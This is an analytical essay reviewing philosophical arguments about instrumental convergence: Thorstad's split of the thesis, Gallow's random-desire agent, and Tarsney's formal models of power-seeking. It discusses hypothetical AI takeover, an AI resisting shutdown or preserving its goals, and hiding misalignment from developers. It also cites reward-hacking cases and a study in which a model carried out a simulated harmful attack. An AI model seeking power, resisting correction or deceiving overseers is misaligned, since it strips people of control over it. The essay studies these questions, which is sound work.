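Thorstad divides the instrumental convergence thesis into three claims. The first, *Goal Realization*, is that certain means would help to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. The second, *Goal Pursuit*, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means. The third, *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, is that these agents would be likely to pursue those means so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power.

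Bostrom's formal statement joins the first two claims with the word "implying." Thorstad notes that later authors often define the thesis as Goal Realization alone, then assume or argue that Goal Pursuit follows.

It is unsafe to infer that AI will pursue power from the fact that power is useful, because an agent usually has several goals at once, and an action that advances most of them may set back another by more. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank is an example. Suppose the robbery would advance nine of his ten goals by 1 point each but set back the tenth, other people's welfare, by 20. Taking all ten goals together, the robbery would leave him 11 points worse off, so he refuses even if he is certain to get away with it.

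The chess robot and the paperclip maximiser make the inference from power's usefulness to its pursuit look safer than it is, because a machine with only one goal has nothing to weigh against gaining power. For AI systems with several goals, Thorstad thinks defenders of the inference must show that the systems would care so little about the consequences that they would accept humanity's disempowerment in order to gain power.

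Gallow makes a similar distinction without relying on scruples. He is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might fail anyway. He warns that people often say an AI "will be incentivised" to get resources without making clear whether they mean that having the resources would be useful to it or that trying to get them would be rational. The first claim is easier to defend, but only the second helps us predict what the AI will do.

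Even Goal Realization depends on a comparison that Bostrom left unstated. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* isolates this premise by asking what it means to promote a goal. Arbital's overpriced plane ticket promotes the goal of reaching San Francisco if the comparison is with doing nothing, and power promotes nearly any goal by that standard, but it doesn't follow that an agent will seek either. The inference is much stronger if power promotes the goal better than the best alternative does, but to establish that we have to know what the alternatives are.

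The step to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit concerns how much power an agent seeks. Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' theorems don't establish this step, because the theorems are mainly about avoiding shutdown. A machine's resistance to shutdown helps explain why people might fail to stop it from disempowering humanity, but not why it would try to do so.

His third claim is stronger than the argument requires, because it covers a wide range of agents when a single agent that succeeded would be enough for a catastrophe. If only one advanced system in a hundred pursued power that far, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit would be false, but the danger could still be serious, although the other 99 might help to stop it. A defender who argues from that one system, however, can no longer rely on a claim about most goals and has to explain why that system would have the goals it has.

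### The argument from misalignment

The usual explanation is that people will fail to give AI systems the goals they intend. Thorstad calls this the *argument from misalignment* and states it with two premises: people will soon build and use a wide range of misaligned agents, and such agents would be likely to pursue some means far enough to disempower humanity permanently. These premises are supposed to imply Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

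His main objection is that the evidence supports the first premise only if "misaligned" means something mild, while the second premise holds only if it means something severe. For example, a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea has an undesirable goal. Systems with such flaws are quite likely, but we have no reason to expect one to take over the world to make people drink more tea.

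Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that would be severe enough. In *catastrophic underweighting*, the agent treats human disempowerment as far less bad than it should. In *rapid swamping*, it values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of success at that goal outweighs the disempowerment.

Suppose people want a system to value their disempowerment at −1,000,000, on a scale where finishing its task is worth 100. A system that values it at −50 gives it far too little weight, and will disempower them if it can't finish the task otherwise. Another system might use the right figure but also value each paperclip at 1. If taking over would let it make ten million paperclips, their value would outweigh the harm. A system that values disempowerment at −990,000 is also misaligned, but it will leave people alone when it could gain only 100.

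Defenders give several reasons to expect misalignment. People often reward something that only resembles what they want. Researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Russell imagines a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible, which gives everyone tumours so that it can test its drugs on them. Goals can also generalise badly. An agent that learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful kept chopping as fast as it could in new places until no trees were left. A system that wanted to disempower people would also have a reason to hide this from its developers.

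Thorstad accepts that failures like these will happen and that some will escape detection, but he denies that they come close to being as severe as the second premise requires. He also points out that many of the examples involve very simple systems. A designer who has to write a goal as a formula can easily leave out something important, but a system that understands human instructions might fill in what she left out. He illustrated this with Russell's case, giving GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asking whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours. It said no, because its goal would be to save lives without creating unnecessary harm.

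Like GPT-4o's answer about collecting keys, this is better evidence of understanding than of behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, found that an Anthropic model often went ahead with an attack in simulated replays of a cybersecurity test, even where it said, when asked separately, that the attack would harm real people. A model's answers can therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour during a long task. The finding doesn't show that the model wanted power for itself, since it was trying to complete its assigned task. It was also running without its usual cyber safeguards, and the researchers could not establish what caused the behaviour.

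Thorstad objects to inferring severe misalignment from mild misalignment, and this objection doesn't depend on GPT-4o's answers. He also expects more capable systems to misgeneralise less, a prediction that needs evidence about their behaviour.

### An agent with random desires

Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, has desires, and that without careful design these desires would be a random sample of all possible desires. He then asks what we could predict about her choices just from her being rational.

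He assigns a random number to each complete way the world could turn out, representing how well it would satisfy Sia's desires. The average is the same for every outcome, and numbers equally far above and below it are equally probable. The numbers are also independent, so knowing how much Sia likes one outcome doesn't help us predict how much she would like another.

If Sia makes a single choice between two acts, these assumptions favour neither. Whatever the acts are, she is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second. With three or more acts, however, some may be likelier choices than others, and the first of Gallow's three biases is towards acts that leave less to chance. If the random numbers follow the same bell curve for every outcome, the size of this bias depends on

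$$\lVert P_A \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of outcome $W$ if Sia does $A$. An act with one certain outcome scores 1, and a fair coin toss between two outcomes scores about 0.71.

The bias comes from averaging. A certain outcome may be one that Sia loves or one that she hates. A coin toss mixes two outcomes, so its expected utility is less often extreme, and the best of several acts usually has an unusually high expected utility. (The certain outcome is also more likely to be her worst option.)

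The effect is modest. If Sia can choose one certain outcome or either of two coin tosses between other outcomes, she picks the certain one about 37% of the time and each coin toss about 32%. In Gallow's own illustration, three acts have probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. He also proves that in a one-off choice among three acts, she has at least a 25% chance of picking each one, so no act can have more than a 50% chance.

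Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources or technology generally leaves less to chance. If Sia improves her own mind, she may find it harder to predict what she will choose later. If she tries to eliminate people, the result may depend on how they respond.

His second bias is towards preserving desires, which supports one of Bostrom's claims. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*, or accept new desires that will lead her to choose *a*. If she cares only about which prize she gets, half of her possible desires favour *b* and give her a reason to keep her desires. The other half favour *a*, which she gets either way, so she has no reason to prefer either option. If she settles such ties by tossing a coin, she keeps her desires three times in four.

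The bias is weaker but still present if Sia may also care about the change itself. Getting *a* with her old desires and getting *a* with new ones are then separate outcomes, each with its own random number. Counting *b*, there are three outcomes, and two of them require her to keep her desires, so she keeps them two-thirds of the time.

In both calculations, Sia judges the whole future by the desires she has now. Southan, Ward and Semler single out this premise in their objection about timing. Showing that she should resist the change requires the further premise that her present goal covers what happens after she stops having it. An agent that wants a forest to be standing in a hundred years has such a goal, but one that only wants to act on whatever it currently wants does not. Tarsney sets the issue aside in his model by assuming that agents are certain their utilities won't change.

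### More choices without more power

Gallow's third bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize on each of five days. She can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. On the last day she has to take what is there. The chance that the first prize is her favourite is one in five, so the chance that she waits on the first day is four in five. With 100 prizes, that chance would be 99 in 100.

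This holds for two kinds of planner. A *resolute* agent picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it, and four of the five plans begin with waiting. A *sophisticated* agent decides based on what it predicts it will choose later, so it compares today's prize with the best of the others. Gallow notes that in other decisions the size of the bias may differ between the two.

This bias can evidently be large, and waiting for a better prize looks much like keeping one's options open by acquiring resources. Gallow denies that power-seeking follows, because a choice can allow more choices without guaranteeing them. In his example, Sia plays Russian roulette. She can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or pull the trigger, with a one-in-six chance of killing herself. If she survives, she faces the same decision again, up to five times in all. She has six plans, since she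 can take the safe option on any of the five turns or never take it. Five of the six begin with pulling the trigger. If each plan is equally likely to suit her desires, she will probably risk her life on the first turn, which is the opposite of what Bostrom's thesis predicts.

Gallow also doesn't think a bias towards more choices would clearly lead Sia to eliminate people. People might end her existence and so her choices, but other agents also tend to force decisions on those around them, so she might face fewer choices in a future without people. People might threaten her present desires, but they might also help satisfy them. And a bias can make an act more likely without making it likely. Someone picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either.

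When Gallow posted a draft of the paper online, a commenter objected that none of his models included an act like gaining resources or improving technology. The commenter suggested a model with a million turns, in which an agent can make small changes to 1,000 numbers that describe the world and can also build up resources that give it more control later. The commenter thought that most random goals would clearly favour building up resources early. Gallow replied that he wasn't confident either way, because two of the biases his paper describes conflict in this case. More plans begin with gaining resources, but those plans leave somewhat more to chance.

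The independence assumption matters a great deal here. An agent that just wants known digits of pi prefers a world with a quadrillion of them and many stolen computers to a world with a trillion and no stolen computers. In Gallow's model, Sia's desire for each world is a separate random draw, so the extra digits give us no reason to expect her to prefer the first world. Another commenter found independence counterintuitive for worlds that share features.

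Gallow models desires this way because, if we know nothing about Sia's desires, we can't assume that she cares about digits and not about how she gets them. For example, she might prefer not to interrupt her calculations to repurpose people's atoms. He calls a decision a *grand-world* decision if no two acts can lead to the same outcome, and argues that real decisions are like this.

The argument succeeds against anyone who claims to predict power-seeking while knowing nothing about an AI's goals, but few people who expect power-seeking are that ignorant. The same issue arose with the button-pressing robot in the last theorems, where convergence disappeared when the robot's goal could depend on every button it pressed. To restore convergence, a defender has to assume that an AI's goals are mostly about results, such as digits or deliveries, and much less about the steps that lead to them.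 That assumption is reasonable for many machines people would pay for, but it doesn't follow from rationality.

*The Veto Variable* tries to answer Gallow without drawing goals at random. If a goal requires an agent to keep running for some time, people's ability to interrupt it makes success less likely, whatever else the goal involves, so the agent has something to gain from weakening that ability. But the paper concedes that the direction of an incentive isn't enough to predict what the agent will do without knowing the incentive's size. The agent may have no way of weakening people's control that gains it more than it loses.

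### One outcome or two

Tarsney also generates goals at random, but in his model they depend only on final outcomes. His agent maximises expected utility as it moves through a *decision tree*, where some branches depend on its own choices and others on chance. Each strategy the agent could follow produces a *lottery*, meaning a probability for each final outcome. In Tarsney's simplest sense of power, one position is more powerful than another if it makes available every lottery that the other does, and at least one more. If $\mathcal{L}(t)$ is the set of lotteries available from position $t$, then $t_1$ is more powerful than $t_2$ when

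$$\mathcal{L}(t_2) \subset \mathcal{L}(t_1)$$

He assumes little about how the random goals arise, only that swapping the utilities of two outcomes doesn't make a goal more or less probable, that no range of possible goals has zero probability, and that the agent is almost certain to value some outcomes more than others. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't require the utilities of different outcomes to be independent.

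Tarsney then distinguishes three strengths of convergence for a choice between a more powerful and a less powerful position. Power is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one, *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. In each case, the condition must hold for every way of generating goals that meets his assumptions.

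Suppose one branch leads to outcome $o_1$ only, and another lets the agent choose $o_1$ or $o_2$. If exact ties between the two outcomes have zero probability, half of random agents prefer $o_2$ and take the second branch. The rest prefer $o_1$, which they can get from either branch, so they toss a coin. The probability that a random agent picks the second branch is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{3}{4}$$

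Sia kept her desires three times out of four for the same reason. Tarsney proves in general that power in this sense is strictly convergent. It is not absolutely convergent, because an agent that prefers $o_1$ gains nothing from the extra option.

A third of the agents that take the second branch do so only because of a coin toss. If that branch has any drawback, they will take the first one instead, and the second branch's share will fall from three-quarters to at most a half. The tendency is more robust when the extra power is greater. If the second branch offers ten outcomes including $o_1$, nine agents in ten strictly prefer it, and a small enough drawback will change few of their choices. Both cases count as strict convergence, so the term doesn't indicate whether a tendency would persist despite the ordinary drawbacks of getting power.

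Tarsney derives absolute convergence from a more demanding kind of power, which expands the agent's options in every direction. For example, suppose an agent faces three outcomes with a probability of 1/3 each, and more computing power would let it move up to 1/15 of probability from any outcome to any other. Unless it values all three equally, it can use this power to improve its prospects. If the outcomes are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, moving 1/15 from the worst to the best raises its expected utility from 0.5 to about 0.57. To gain this power, it would accept a risk of nearly 12% of getting the worst outcome instead.

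These results give some support to Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists. An agent that has been destroyed can no longer affect anything, so only one lottery is available to it. If it survives, it can get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and usually others too. Free information doesn't remove any options, because the agent can always ignore it. Tarsney acknowledges that the arguments about survival and information are slightly idealised, and that the argument about resources is more so, since it relies on money or energy being useful for any end.

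Real options seldom fit these definitions, because most acts that make some lotteries available rule out others. Tarsney therefore also compares positions after relabelling their outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues did. Having more options in this looser sense doesn't guarantee that more agents will choose them. In his counterexample, going up leads to a single lottery, and going down leads to a choice of two (or any mixture of them):

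| Option | Probability of $o_1$ | Probability of $o_2$ | Probability of $o_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

If we swap the labels $o_1$ and $o_2$, the lottery from going up becomes the first of the two from going down, so going down offers a copy of what going up offers, plus a second lottery. But agents still split evenly, because those that prefer $o_1$ to $o_2$ go up and those that prefer $o_2$ go down. The second lottery only appeals to agents that would have gone down anyway. To show that most agents choose the more powerful position, Tarsney has to require that that position extend the relabelled options in every direction.

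### Power without a single scale

All of these definitions leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that this is unavoidable, using two agents with different kinds of goal. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One agent is easy to please and values three of them at 1 and the fourth at 0. The other is hard to please and values one of them at 1 and the other three at 0. The first two rows of this table follow his proof, and the third adds a position of near-absolute power:

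| What the agent can do | Expected utility if easy to please | Expected utility if hard to please |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome, leaving the others equally likely | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Give one outcome a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Give one outcome a probability of 97% and the others 1% each | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Given the first two options, the easy-to-please agent chooses the one that rules out its one bad outcome, and the hard-to-please agent chooses the one that makes its one good outcome more likely. Under Tarsney's assumptions, nearly all random agents could be easy to please, or nearly all could be hard to please. The assumptions therefore don't determine which option most agents will choose, and no complete ranking by power can be even weakly convergent.

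A numerical score wouldn't solve the problem. Tarsney considers taking every possible set of outcomes, finding the highest probability the agent could give it, and averaging the results. This seems a natural measure of how much an agent can influence, and it gives the first two options in the table the same score. Yet almost all agents might choose the first option, or almost all might choose the second, depending on where their goals come from. To predict the choice, we need to know something about how the goals are produced, such as how training shapes an AI's goals.

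Near-absolute power is different because it serves both kinds of goal well. In this example, the easy-to-please agent would still rather rule out its bad outcome, because that guarantees it everything it wants. The hard-to-please agent would give up a lot to move from the second row to the third. Tarsney concludes that near-absolute power would tempt most expected-utility maximisers, unless they already expect to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it.

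Such power would also lessen the conflict between Gallow's biases. An agent that can reliably bring about almost any outcome has many plans to choose from, and each leaves little to chance. But trying to gain that power may still be a gamble, and an agent has to take this into account when deciding whether to try.

An agent can have even absolute power, as Tarsney defines it, without taking power from anyone else. He imagines friends ordering a pizza together, all so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them proposed. Each can get any pizza, so each has absolute power over the order. When agents want different things and won't defer to one another, power must be at least partly rivalrous, but Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent that seeks power would also seek to disempower others.

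His model also leaves out agents that are averse to seeking power in itself. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, aversion to seeking power is no more likely than attraction to it, so random agents might still tend to seek power on balance. But developers are not trying to produce random agents. If they train a system to dislike seeking power and the training has any effect, aversion becomes more likely than attraction.

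Tarsney points out that exact probabilities may not matter much for deciding whether to worry, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power would be more than enough. He would most like to know how likely such an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it worse off. Calculating that would require a well-justified probability distribution over the goals it might have, and an estimate of what it would have to risk.
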